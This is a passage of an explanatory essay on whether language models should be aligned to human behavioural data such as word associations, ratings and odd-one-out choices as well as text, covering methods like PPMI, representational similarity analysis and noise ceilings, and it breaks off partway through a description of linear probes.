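# Aligning large language models to human semantic judgements: the case for behavioural data alongside text

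## How human judgements of meaning are collected and compared with models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what words mean mostly from text. Psychologists study meaning by asking people to name the first thing that "banana" brings to mind, to rate how pleasant the word is, or to pick the odd one out from a banana, a lemon and a canary. Each response is a semantic judgement. These responses are behavioural data, as opposed to text, which people write for other readers. Researchers can give a language model the same tasks, and its answers only partly agree with people's. It is an open question whether developers should address this gap, in particular by aligning models to behavioural data as well as to text.

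*Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared people's first answers to the cue word "beach" with those of three fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024, prompting each model 100 times. Of the people, 47% answered "sand", and the group gave 30 different answers in total. Mistral answered "sand" 49% of the time and gave 17 different answers. Llama gave only four different answers, with "sand" at 31%. Qwen, the largest of the three, answered "sand" every time. None of Qwen's answers would look odd individually, since "sand" is the most common human answer, but a hundred people would never all give the same one. Which model seems most human-like therefore depends largely on how one collects the human answers and what one counts as a match.

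### How text becomes word vectors, and how developers make a language model

Text carries information about meaning because related words tend to appear near the same words. "Banana" and "lemon" both occur near "peel", "juice" and "ripe", while "hammer" seldom does. A program can count which words occur near which across billions of words of text, then compress each word's row of counts into a list of perhaps 300 numbers, called the word's vector. One can picture the vector as a position in a space where words used in similar contexts lie close together, and a set of such vectors is called a text-derived space. Richie, Aka and Bhatia (2022), in *Free Association in a Neural Network*, note that statistics of this kind can predict associations between pairs of words such as "stork" and "baby". Some popular methods skip the explicit counting and train a small neural network to predict a word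 from its neighbours, which is roughly equivalent.

A language model is a far larger network. Its internal numbers, called parameters, start out random. During pretraining, the network receives an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next piece, which is a word or part of a word. After every batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct next piece would have had a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's choices between answers (preference data), and on problems whose solutions a program can check.

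A large language model has no single vector for a word. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word in its context, so "bank" has different hidden states beside "river" and beside "loan". Getting one vector per word therefore requires choosing a context. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tried several with eight models in *From Associations to Activations*. For instance, they averaged a noun's hidden states over 50 sentences from the web, or took them while the model processed a question about the noun's meaning. They also built a second description of each model from its answers in two tasks. In one, the model named five associates of a cue, and in the other it picked the two most closely related words out of 16. The picking task reproduced the hidden-state similarities substantially better than free association did, so a model's free associations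 are a rather indirect guide to how it organises words internally. The same may be true of people, but this can't be checked in the same way because people's hidden states can't be read.

### What researchers ask people

Free association is the oldest of the tasks. Francis Galton used it around 1880 to study his own mind, and Freud later used it on patients. The largest English collection comes from a volunteer project, Small World of Words, which De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2019) describe in *The "Small World of Words" English word association norms*. Volunteers see 14 to 18 cue words on a web page, one at a time, and type the first three words that come to mind for each. About 88,700 people took part between 2011 and 2018. After the team removed careless participants and trimmed the data to 100 people per cue, 12,217 cues and 3,665,100 responses remained, counting blanks.

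Each person gives three answers because some cues have one dominant answer. For "brewery", 85% of first responses were "beer", and only the later responses show what else people connect with breweries. The drawback is that one answer can prompt the next. Of the 25 people who answered "moon" to the cue "sun", 13 gave "star" second, compared with only one of the other 75. De Deyne and colleagues found strong evidence of such chaining in roughly 1% of the sequences they tested, so the flaw seems tolerable.

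The makeup of the volunteers is a more serious limit. Their average age was 36, 62% were women, and 81% of those who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. The data set therefore records what well-educated English speakers with internet access associate with a word. Small World of Words' *Research resources* page also lists a Dutch collection from 2013, which came before the English one, and later ones in German, Mandarin, Rioplatense Spanish and Slovenian. These non-English collections range from 1,000 cues for Slovenian to 12,571 for Dutch. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave the English cues to three language models in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, which provides researchers with a matching set of machine associations.

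Rating norms are more directed, because the researcher names a property and people score each word on it. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 5,553 words on nine scales. Three concern emotion: arousal, valence (how positive or negative the word is) and dominance (how much control one feels). The others are concreteness, ease of imagining, familiarity, the age at which one learned the word, the size of what it refers to, and how masculine or feminine it seems. Each word received about 33 ratings per scale, from a pool of 829 people around the University of Glasgow whose mean age was under 22. The team also split 379 ambiguous words by meaning, so "bank (money)" and "bank (river)" have separate ratings. A text-derived space with one vector per spelling cannot make this distinction.

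Ratings of concreteness and ease of imagining correlate at 0.91 in the Glasgow data, so a model that predicts both has not passed two independent tests.

*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) reports ratings of 39,707 words by 3,500 online raters. People judged either how strongly they experience a thing through touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body, or how much they act on it with the mouth, hand, foot, head or torso. Lynott and colleagues asked about each sense separately because people who rate "sensory experience" in general tend to neglect sound, taste and touch. Each word's eleven average scores form a vector. Each axis of the resulting behaviour-derived space has a plain meaning, unlike the axes of a text-derived space.

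The list in Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, is the most detailed of the three, with about 65 scales. Binder and colleagues included only aspects of experience for which the brain probably has a distinguishable system, so the list covers much more than the senses. Raters consider whether a thing has a fixed location, as on a map, whether it is likely to have consequences, whether it makes them afraid, and whether they have personal experience of using it. Ratings this detailed take a lot of work to collect, so the vocabulary is very small. Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, could use only 534 words from it, compared with tens of thousands for each text-derived space.

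The odd-one-out task lets participants decide which properties to compare. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, showed online workers three photographs side by side and asked them to click on the object that fitted least, without defining "fitting". The 12,340 participants made 4.70 million choices about 1,854 objects, which is still less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

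When people pick the odd one out of three objects, they also judge that the other two belong together. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* therefore defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together, across all the third objects that might appear beside them. If a banana and a lemon appeared in eight triplets and people rejected the third object in six, their similarity would be 6/8, or 0.75. Each pair in THINGS appears about eight times on average, which makes a single pair's score rather coarse, so Hebart and colleagues fitted an algorithm that describes every object on 66 shared dimensions. When a text-only model is compared with these judgements, some of any mismatch may arise because people saw photographs showing the objects' colours and shapes, while the model receives only their names.

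### From answers to similarities

Unlike ratings, which are already numbers, associations are words and have to be turned into vectors in a few steps. The example below uses invented counts for ten people responding to each of four cues. The number after each arrow is a score, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Cue | yellow | fruit | sour | bird | tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 4 → 0.678 | 6 → 1.415 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
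| lemon | 2 → 0 | 3 → 0.415 | 5 → 2 | 0 | 0 |
| canary | 4 → 0.678 | 0 | 0 | 6 → 2 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 → 2 |

Raw counts have a weakness: some responses are common whatever the cue. In the real English data "money", "food" and "water" come up for a great many cues, and sharing one of them says little about two words. Positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI, corrects for this by asking how much more often a response follows this cue than it follows cues in general:

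PPMI(r | c) = max(0, log₂( p(r | c) / p(r) ))

Here p(r | c) is the share of people who give response r to cue c, and p(r) is the average of that share over all cues. For "banana" and "fruit", the share is 6/10 = 0.6. "Fruit" makes up 9 of the 40 responses in the whole table, or 0.225. The ratio is 2.67, and its base-2 logarithm is 1.415. For "lemon" and "yellow", the share is 0.2, compared with 0.25 overall. The logarithm is negative, so the formula sets the score to zero, the same as if nobody had answered "yellow" to "lemon". "Sour" is given only in response to "lemon", so it scores 2, the highest value possible with four cues.

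Each row of scores is now a vector. The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ² )

"Banana" and "lemon" share only "fruit", so the numerator is 1.415 × 0.415 = 0.587. Dividing this by the product of the two vectors' lengths, 1.569 and 2.043, gives a similarity of 0.18. By the same steps, "banana" and "canary", which share "yellow", score 0.14, and "lemon" and "canary" score 0. On raw counts, "banana" and "lemon" would have scored 0.58. The weighting lowers their similarity mostly because "sour" is so distinctive of lemons, and a table of only four cues exaggerates the effect.

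These choices matter a good deal in practice. De Deyne and colleagues tested several recipes against seven collections of human similarity and relatedness ratings, and PPMI beat raw association strength on every one. A further step did better still in most cases. It lets similarity travel along indirect paths, so that two cues with no response in common can count as related if their responses are themselves related. If P is the table of PPMI scores with each row rescaled to sum to 1, the new table is

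G = I + αP + α²P² + … = (I − αP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α, a number below 1, makes longer paths count for less. From the same responses, average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.64 for raw strengths to 0.81 with indirect paths. A claim that associations predict human similarity well, or badly, is therefore partly a claim about the recipe.

### Comparing two spaces

A 300-number vector from text and an 11-number vector from the Lancaster ratings have no axes in common, so one cannot subtract one from the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare brain recordings with other data, gets round this by comparing only the pattern of similarities. One takes the words that both spaces contain, computes the cosine for every pair within each space, and correlates the two lists. Hussain and colleagues write it in this form:

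ρ = cor( vec(S₁), vec(S₂) )

S₁ and S₂ are the two tables of pairwise cosines. "vec" lists the entries above the diagonal so that each pair counts once, and "cor" is the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the entries rather than their sizes.

The earlier association table gave banana–lemon 0.18, banana–canary 0.14 and lemon–canary 0. An invented text-derived space might give the same pairs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.25. Both spaces rank banana–lemon first but order the other two pairs differently, so the differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1. Without ties, Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is a difference in rank and n is the number of pairs. For these three pairs, it gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The text-derived cosines are much larger, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula uses only ranks.

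Three pairs are far too few to conclude anything. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has about 12.5 million pairs, from which Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000. But most pairs in a large vocabulary are barely related (banana and Tuesday, for example), and the correlation depends heavily on how each space happens to order them. RSA also measures how much two spaces agree without showing what they disagree about. Two spaces can differ in a way that matters, for example on whether a word is pleasant, and still correlate fairly well because they agree on so much else.

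### The noise ceiling

No model can predict human judgements perfectly, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. Suppose 60% of people who see a triplet reject the first object, 30% the second and 10% the third. The best possible guess is the first object, and it will be right 60% of the time. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variation.

To measure the ceiling that disagreement between people sets on prediction accuracy, Hebart and colleagues showed each of 1,000 triplets about 40 times, to many different people. The ceiling was around 68%. Their 66-dimensional description of the objects predicted 64% of choices that were not used in training. Blind guessing would reach 33%, so the description covers nearly nine tenths of the distance between chance and the ceiling.

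When the same person saw the same triplet again, 16 to 20 triplets later, the ceiling was 86%. That figure is probably too high, since people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, a good part of what looks like noise between people seems to be stable differences between individuals, which a model of the average person cannot capture. The 68% ceiling applies to predicting the answers of an unknown person, and a model with information about the particular person could in principle exceed it.

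The ceiling on a model's score also depends on the measure. If the score is the chance of matching a random person's answer to "beach", the best a model can do is always answer "sand", which is right 47% of the time. A model that reproduced the full human distribution of 30 answers would score lower, because about half its guesses would be words that few people give. It would score higher than the "sand" model on a measure that compares the model's distribution of answers with the human one. A percentage for human-likeness therefore means little unless the task and measure are stated.

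### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers who compare spaces often describe a high match as alignment. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, for example, the term refers to the similarity between a network's responses and people's when the network is treated as a participant in the odd-one-out task. In AI safety, however, a system is aligned if it acts in accordance with human intentions and values. The two meanings are easily confused. Hussain and colleagues present their comparison of word vectors as relevant to "evaluating and aligning large language models", which could be read in either sense.

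The Glasgow scale for how masculine or feminine a word seems shows why the difference matters. A model that predicted those ratings exactly would be perfectly aligned with the raters in the first sense, but it would be badly misaligned in the second if the same associations influenced which applicants it recommended to recruiters for a job as an electrician or a secretary. The worry is plausible, since Abramski and colleagues present both the human and the machine associations as material for studying harmful gender stereotypes. A model trained to match human associations is likely to learn the stereotypes too.

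Predicting human ratings does not require understanding them. A file containing the Glasgow Norms, a set of human ratings of words, can reproduce every rating by lookup. Accurate predictions for new words, and predictions that adjust when the context changes, would be better evidence that a model grasps why people find a word unpleasant. Still, matching human semantic judgements can help align a model with human values, because even an assistant designed to avoid harm will hurt people if it misjudges how frightening or insulting a word is to the reader.

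## The arguments for and against text as the only target

Developers already train assistants on preference data as well as text, but people who pick the better of two answers are judging whole answers, so their choices reveal little about what they associate with a word or which things they find more alike. There are four main arguments for collecting that information too. They are largely independent, so someone who doubts that a machine needs senses, for example, can still think that text gives a skewed picture of common objects such as bananas.

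### The obvious goes unwritten

1. People seldom write what their readers already know, and they write a great deal about what is unusual or important.
2. The frequency of something in text is therefore a poor guide to how common or typical it is.
3. A model that learns only from text will absorb these distorted frequencies.
4. So developers should correct the distortion by asking people directly.

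Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this distortion "reporting bias" and illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" occurs 15 times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about three times as often per mile as cars, while planes flew some 80 million miles per crash. Yet the text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias by saying that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, and that they prefer to talk about what interests people.

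Colour is a convenient test because people agree on the colour of a banana but rarely mention it. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, had online workers rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", since writers have little reason to mention the colour unless it is unexpected. For objects with one typical colour, the predictions of language models of the time had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with phrase counts from the books and only 0.40 with the workers' ratings. Paik and colleagues concluded that text-only training inherently limits what a model can understand.

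Later results contradict that conclusion, at least for colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger text-only models on the same objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 named the right colour for 82% of the single-colour objects and Google's PaLM for 81%. Choosing colours by the phrase counts would give 44%, and the best of the earlier models managed 43%. Larger versions of PaLM also agreed more with people and slightly less with the books. Without examples, PaLM scored only 53%, so much of the knowledge was in the model but did not show in its answers until the prompt made the task clear.

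Gordon and Van Durme had already described how a reader can learn from text what nobody states. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that glasses often break when dropped. A program that counts neighbouring words misses these clues, whereas a large model has to predict whole passages in which they matter. Liu and colleagues also allow that the large models may have memorised longer passages that state the typical colour outright. Under either explanation, the information was in the text, and the premise that a model simply absorbs raw frequencies is weak.

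Reporting bias may still matter for information that people neither state nor imply often enough. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for such cases in the captions used to train models on images. Captions rarely express position, number, time or negation. For example, people don't usually write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat. By their estimate, only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge web collection, describe where one thing is in relation to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Colour is also easier to learn, because black shoes and a black horse have something visible in common, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

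The open models that Kamath and colleagues tested scored on average 54 points below people on these skills, and neither more data nor larger models closed the gap. Changing the instructions to annotators did help, as suitable instructions led them to mention numbers and positions two to three times as often for the same photographs. The open models, such as LLaVA-1.5, are well behind today's leading assistants, so the result is better evidence of what captions lack than of what current systems can't do. It suggests that the case for behavioural data is strongest for facts that people wouldn't think to mention unless asked.

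### Internal and external language

1. People write to inform, persuade or entertain readers, so text reflects these purposes as well as what the writer thinks.
2. Someone who gives an association or a rating has no reader to inform, so the response reflects that person's own knowledge of the word more directly.
3. A model meant to match people's semantic judgements should learn from whatever reflects that knowledge best.
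4. So it should learn from associations and ratings as well as from text.

De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*, distinguish external language, meaning everything a community says and writes, from internal language, meaning the knowledge in speakers' heads. For example, people very strongly associate "banana" with "yellow", but the two words appear together fairly rarely in text. The argument goes further than reporting bias, because even text that mentioned everything in its true proportions would still have been shaped for a reader.

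The three researchers compared external and internal language as sources of word vectors. For external language they used 2.16 billion words of subtitles, fiction, news, web pages and simple encyclopedia articles. For internal language they used word associations for about 10,000 cues, from an early version of the Small World of Words data. The best association vectors had an average correlation of 0.82 with eight sets of human similarity and relatedness judgements, compared with 0.69 for the best text vectors. Vectors that another team had trained on 840 billion words did hardly better, at 0.70, so a shortage of text did not explain the gap.

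De Deyne and colleagues concede that the result is partly unsurprising, because associations come directly from the kind of knowledge that people use to judge similarity. Associations and similarity judgements are also both brief answers to a psychologist's question, which arguably gives associations an advantage on any test made up of such answers. The text vectors were of an older kind, with only one per word, and a large language model extracts far more from the same text.

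A deeper objection is that text is also human behaviour, recorded on a scale no laboratory could match. What people write depends on what they have in mind, so a model that predicts their next words well must learn a good deal about internal language. Text also comes from a far more varied population than the Small World of Words volunteers, and association tasks introduce distortions such as chaining, where a participant responds to their own previous answer instead of the cue.

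Which source is better probably depends on what the model is for. An assistant that mentions a banana should usually leave out the colour, as a considerate writer would, so external language is the right target. Internal language matters more when the assistant has to anticipate thoughts that a person won't voice, for example when it judges whether the wording of a medical leaflet will make readers think of death.

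### Learning meaning through the senses

1. People learn many meanings partly by seeing, touching, feeling and acting.
2. Text carries only some of what they learn in this way.
3. Behavioural data, such as ratings of touch or choices between photographs, carry more of it.
4. So a model that trains on text alone will lack part of the meaning of many words, and behavioural data can supply some of what is missing.

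Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this grounding argument in 2020. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages that two people on separate islands send each other. It can keep up small talk, but when one of the islanders faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Paik and colleagues, who borrowed the octopus for their title, add that people can tell from a banana's colour whether it is good to eat, since a green one isn't ripe and a brown one may be past its best.

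The bear example no longer works quite as intended, because people have written about bears at length and a current chatbot will give sensible advice about them. A defender of the argument can answer that the chatbot still doesn't know what a bear is, but that is a different claim. Researchers can test whether a text-only model can predict the judgements that people base on experience. No score on a semantic task could refute the claim that the model doesn't understand, however well it predicts.

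On prediction, blind people are the most difficult case for the grounding argument. Someone blind from birth can know that bananas are yellow and flamingos pink, and must have learned this from what other people say. Language also carries finer information about appearance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, cite work that used verbal descriptions of images to estimate how similar people find them, and did so more accurately than earlier work using vision models. But blind people can connect what they hear about yellow to bananas they know by touch and taste, so their case shows only that language can stand in for one sense, not for all of them.

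Adding vision does not automatically close the gap either. Paik and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that learns from images with captions, recovered typical colours better than text-only models of its day. But *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared people and vision-language models on a finer task, placing a word at an exact point on a colour grid. The better models handled "banana" and "pumpkin" well, and even reproduced people's tendency to remember such things as more vividly coloured than they are. In general, though, the models got the broad colour right but missed the particular shade that people converge on. They also made some clear errors, such as choosing green for "wheat" and pink for "ruby".

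Even if the grounding argument is sound, it does not obviously support using behavioural data. A model trained on numerical ratings of how strongly people experience velvet through touch has still not felt velvet. If understanding requires experience, models need cameras, microphones and robot bodies. Ratings help only under the weaker claim that people's answers contain information about experience that they seldom put into text. That claim is plausible, because tests have found that language models' judgements differ more from people's on sensory and motor properties than on other properties.

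### Concepts before values

1. People express their values through concepts such as cruelty, theft and a fair share.
2. A system that draws the boundaries of these concepts in different places will misread people's values or apply them wrongly to new cases.
3. Semantic judgements reveal where people draw the boundaries.
4. So a system that has to act on human values should learn from semantic judgements.

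Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, make the general case that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already worked out one way in which the failure can happen. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. The standard method for inferring what people want from what they do, inverse reinforcement learning, computes

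P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

where ζ is Alice's route and R is the reward she attaches to each destination. The method assumes that she knows the true layout of the city, and so concludes that she prefers fast food. The remedy is to infer her own picture of the layout, T̃, at the same time:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

In simulated mazes with shortcuts that are easy to miss, the standard method assigned high confidence to the wrong preference in the case like Alice's, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% inferred the right preference in that case and at least 98% did so in three easier ones. The team also derived an upper bound on how much an observer can lose by ignoring T̃. It is proportional to the mismatch between the true layout and the person's picture of it, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each further step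 into the future. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. In the worst case, a small misunderstanding of what someone knows can badly distort an estimate of what they want, especially if they plan far ahead.

However, the "concepts" in this experiment are features that a person notices in a maze, not the meanings of words. The experiment supports the claim that a system can misread people's values by misreading how they see a situation, but it is not evidence that associations or ratings would prevent this.

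For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) prepared 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and recruited 400 people online. Half rated how similar pairs of actions were, which gave over 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The other half rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, such as morality, honesty and compassion. The team also obtained a similarity table for the same actions from each of 20 language models, mostly small ones that turn a sentence into a vector. These tables agreed only modestly with people's similarity ratings, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.40.

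They then gave each table to a simple program that had to discover people's ratings by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of the actions on offer and received its rating, with a little noise. It could try only 25 of the actions while learning, and afterwards had to choose among the other 25 without learning anything further. Similarity is all the program has to go on with a new action. In the team's theoretical analysis, the predicted ratings are

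ŷ = K\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the known ratings, K holds the similarities among the known actions, and K\* holds the similarities between known and new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stealing a quarter has a rating of 10 and paying for a coffee 80, and that the two have nothing in common, so that K drops out. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its similarity is 0.8 to stealing and 0.2 to paying for coffee, the prediction is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24, which is clearly bad. A table that went by topic might put the taxi nearer the café, since both involve paying for something. Swapping the two similarities gives 66, and the program would probably go ahead.

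Programs with more human-like tables did better, especially on unseen actions. Across the models, the correlation between a table's human-likeness and the average morality rating of the unseen actions the program chose was 0.63. There was no reliable correlation for difficulty, perhaps because what is difficult varies so much from person to person. On the other scales, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.61 for integrity. The correlations were weaker during learning. On morality, the more human-like tables even led to slightly more choices rated below 50, though Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly just below 50 and that seriously bad choices became rarer.

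As a control, the team tried a table in which actions counted as similar if their descriptions were about the same length. With this table, the program made 438 immoral choices in 1,000 on unseen actions, compared with 18 when it used the human table. This control rules out little, because sentence length carries no meaning. A more serious worry is that better language models may be both more human-like and better at most other things. Wynn and colleagues partly address this by gradually blending each model's table with the human one, which improved the results for every model. But the human table already covered the unseen actions, so the program had human data about the cases it was tested on. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether similarity judgements about some actions improve choices about others, which developers would need to know.

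When nine large chat models chose actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between human-likeness and average rating fell to 0.10. Wynn and colleagues presume that the models had already learned what they needed for such an easy task from earlier training on human preferences.

Matching people's similarity judgements is also not the same as sharing their values. The researchers built the program to seek high ratings. If they had reversed the sign of every rating, the same table should have helped it find the cruellest actions about as well. Wynn and colleagues themselves call a human-like representation helpful but "not sufficient". Such a representation can also pass on people's prejudices, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models may even amplify them.

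### Similarity changes with context

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people's judgements of similarity change with context, which is a problem for anyone who treats similarity as a fixed quantity. People who had to pick the country most similar to Austria tended to choose Sweden when the alternatives were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary when the alternatives were Sweden and Norway. Including Poland made the division between communist and non-communist countries stand out, while including Norway made geography stand out. The order of comparison also mattered, as people found it more natural to say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea.

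A single table of similarities cannot record how the similarity of two actions depends on the respect in which they are compared. Refusing to pay a taxi driver resembles paying for a coffee in topic and resembles stealing in morals, and a person rating either pair could have topic or morals in mind. Wynn and colleagues asked how similar two actions were without specifying in what respect, and they assumed that similarity is the same in both directions.

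People's similarity judgements change with context. This is a stronger objection to training on a fixed table of similarity scores than to using behavioural data in general, because researchers can vary the context and record how the answers change. In the odd-one-out task, the third object provides a context, but researchers usually average over all third objects, which discards that information. Language models may be well suited to context-dependent data, since their hidden states already change with the surrounding words.

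### A partial match may be worse than none

So far the assumption has been that if a close match to human judgements is useful, a somewhat closer match is somewhat more useful. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give reasons to doubt this. In their theory, a teacher tells a learner about a new object by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?". If the learner's own space gives the opposite answer to a share ε of such questions, each answer conveys only

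C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. With 10% disagreement, C is 0.53, so the learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly matched one. At 30% it needs over eight times as many, and at 50% the answers are worthless. Beyond that point C rises again, because a learner that almost always disagrees with its teacher can simply reverse what it hears. Plotted against the degree of match, the ability to learn from a few examples is therefore U-shaped.

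They tested the prediction on 491 image-recognition models, whose similarities they compared with over 425,000 human judgements. The most human-like models were best at learning new categories from a few examples, and the least human-like models did better than those in the middle. The same pattern held for recognising objects in paintings, toys and other unusual forms. The five most human-like models averaged 62% correct, the five closest to the average 39%, and the five least human-like 51%.

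The curve in the data may not have the cause that the theory describes. In the theory, learning improves again among the least human-like learners because they reverse human judgements. In the experiment, these are just the least human-like models in a collection, and they may have good ways of organising images that have little to do with people's. Comparing different models also doesn't show what happens when developers make one model more human-like. Wynn and colleagues derive no such recovery for learning values. In their analysis, errors only grow as the match gets worse, because the program treats its similarity table as correct. In their simulations, the program did worse with a poor enough table than it would have done by ignoring similarity altogether. Both lines of work nonetheless suggest that a small amount of behavioural data could do nothing for a model, or harm it, even if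 a large amount would help.

### What experiments could check

If reporting bias is the problem, human responses should help a model most with properties that text rarely states or implies, and least with properties that large models can already infer, such as colour. Researchers could sort properties by how often they come up in text, then compare the gain from a batch of human answers with the gain from more text at the same cost. If the human answers helped equally with all properties, that would suggest they were only teaching the model the format of the task.

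The argument from internal language implies that associations should improve predictions of things other than answers to word tasks, such as which words people misremember or which of two leaflets worries them more. If associations improve only predictions of similarity ratings, their advantage is probably due to the association task resembling the rating task.

The modest view of grounding implies that giving a text-only model sensory ratings for some words should improve its predictions for other words, and more so for concrete words like "velvet" than for abstract ones like "justice". A further test is to compare the model with people blind from birth. If a text-only model's judgements of appearance differ from sighted people's because it lacks vision, blind people's judgements should differ in similar ways. If blind people agree with sighted people and the model doesn't, the difference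 must have another cause.

Testing the argument from concepts to values requires an experiment that changes which things a model treats as similar and little else. If the argument is right, a model trained on human similarity judgements about one set of actions should learn a new person's values from fewer examples and make fewer serious mistakes about a different set of actions. Giving a second copy the same amount of training on scrambled judgements would show whether the human content made the difference. The task would have to be hard enough that current chat models don't already get nearly everything right, and the researchers would need to try several amounts of training, in case a small amount makes the model worse. They could also reward a copy trained on the human judgements for choosing harmful actions. If human-like similarities speed up that learning just as much, they help a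 model learn whatever its trainers reward, and its good conduct has to come from something else.

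## Word vectors from text compared with word vectors from behaviour

If people's answers contain information about meaning that text lacks, vectors made from those answers should predict some things better than vectors made from text. Researchers can test this without training a language model. In the broadest comparison, Hussain and colleagues collected 26 sets of word vectors: ten from text, ten from behavioural data and six from recordings of brain activity or eye movements.

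The text vectors are all of the older kind, which gives each word a single vector. Most come from word2vec, a small neural network, its refinement fastText, or GloVe, which compresses counts of neighbouring words. The behavioural sets are more varied. Five of the ten come from free associations, and three of those use the same Small World of Words data. The other five come from the Lancaster sensorimotor ratings, Binder's 65 scales, the THINGS odd-one-out choices, lists of features that people name for each thing, and a pool of similarity and relatedness ratings.

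### How far the spaces agree

Hussain and colleagues compared the spaces pair by pair with RSA, which correlates two lists of word similarities. These are the average correlations within and between the three kinds of data:

| | Text | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Behaviour | | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Brain | | | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.20 between text and behaviour suggests that the two hold different information, but the behaviour-derived spaces are hardly more similar to one another than they are to text. Behaviour therefore doesn't provide a single account of meaning that text misses. In the space based on the Lancaster ratings, two words are close if people experience the things they name through the same senses and limbs. In the space based on associations, they are close if they bring the same words to mind. A word can have quite different neighbours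 in the two spaces without either set being wrong.

The division looks much sharper when each space is compared only with the three others most similar to it. For text spaces, 97% of these were also text, and for behaviour spaces, 93% were also behaviour. Average similarity can be low even when every space closely resembles a few others, and some behaviour spaces were bound to resemble each other because half of them come from associations. The 93% therefore partly reflects which data sets the team included. Still, the kind of data seems to matter more than the algorithm. Two of the association spaces come from a network much like word2vec, with cues and responses in place of neighbouring words, yet the spaces grouped only mildly by algorithm.

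### What a linear probe recovers

RSA can't show which properties of words the spaces represent differently, so Hussain and colleagues also used probes. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a known property of a word from its vector. If it can predict the property for words it wasn't fitted to, the vectors must contain information about that property.

The team screened 3,056 articles for suitable properties and merged the results with existing collections. The resulting database, psychNorms, has 292 sets of norms in 27 categories. Three categories (frequency, diversity of contexts and part of speech) describe how a word behaves in language. The other 24 come from people, either from ratings or from performance, such as how fast they recognise a string of letters as a word. For one set of vectors and one property, such as valence, the procedure is as follows:

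1. Take the words that have both a vector and a valence rating, and divide them into five parts.
2. On four of the parts, find one weight for each position in the vector, so that the weighted sum comes close to the word's rating. The method, ridge regression, chooses the weights w that minimise Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λΣwⱼ², where xᵢ is a word's vector and yᵢ its rating. The second term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from simply memorising the ratings.
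3. Set λ, the strength of the penalty, by trying a range of values on further splits of the same four parts.
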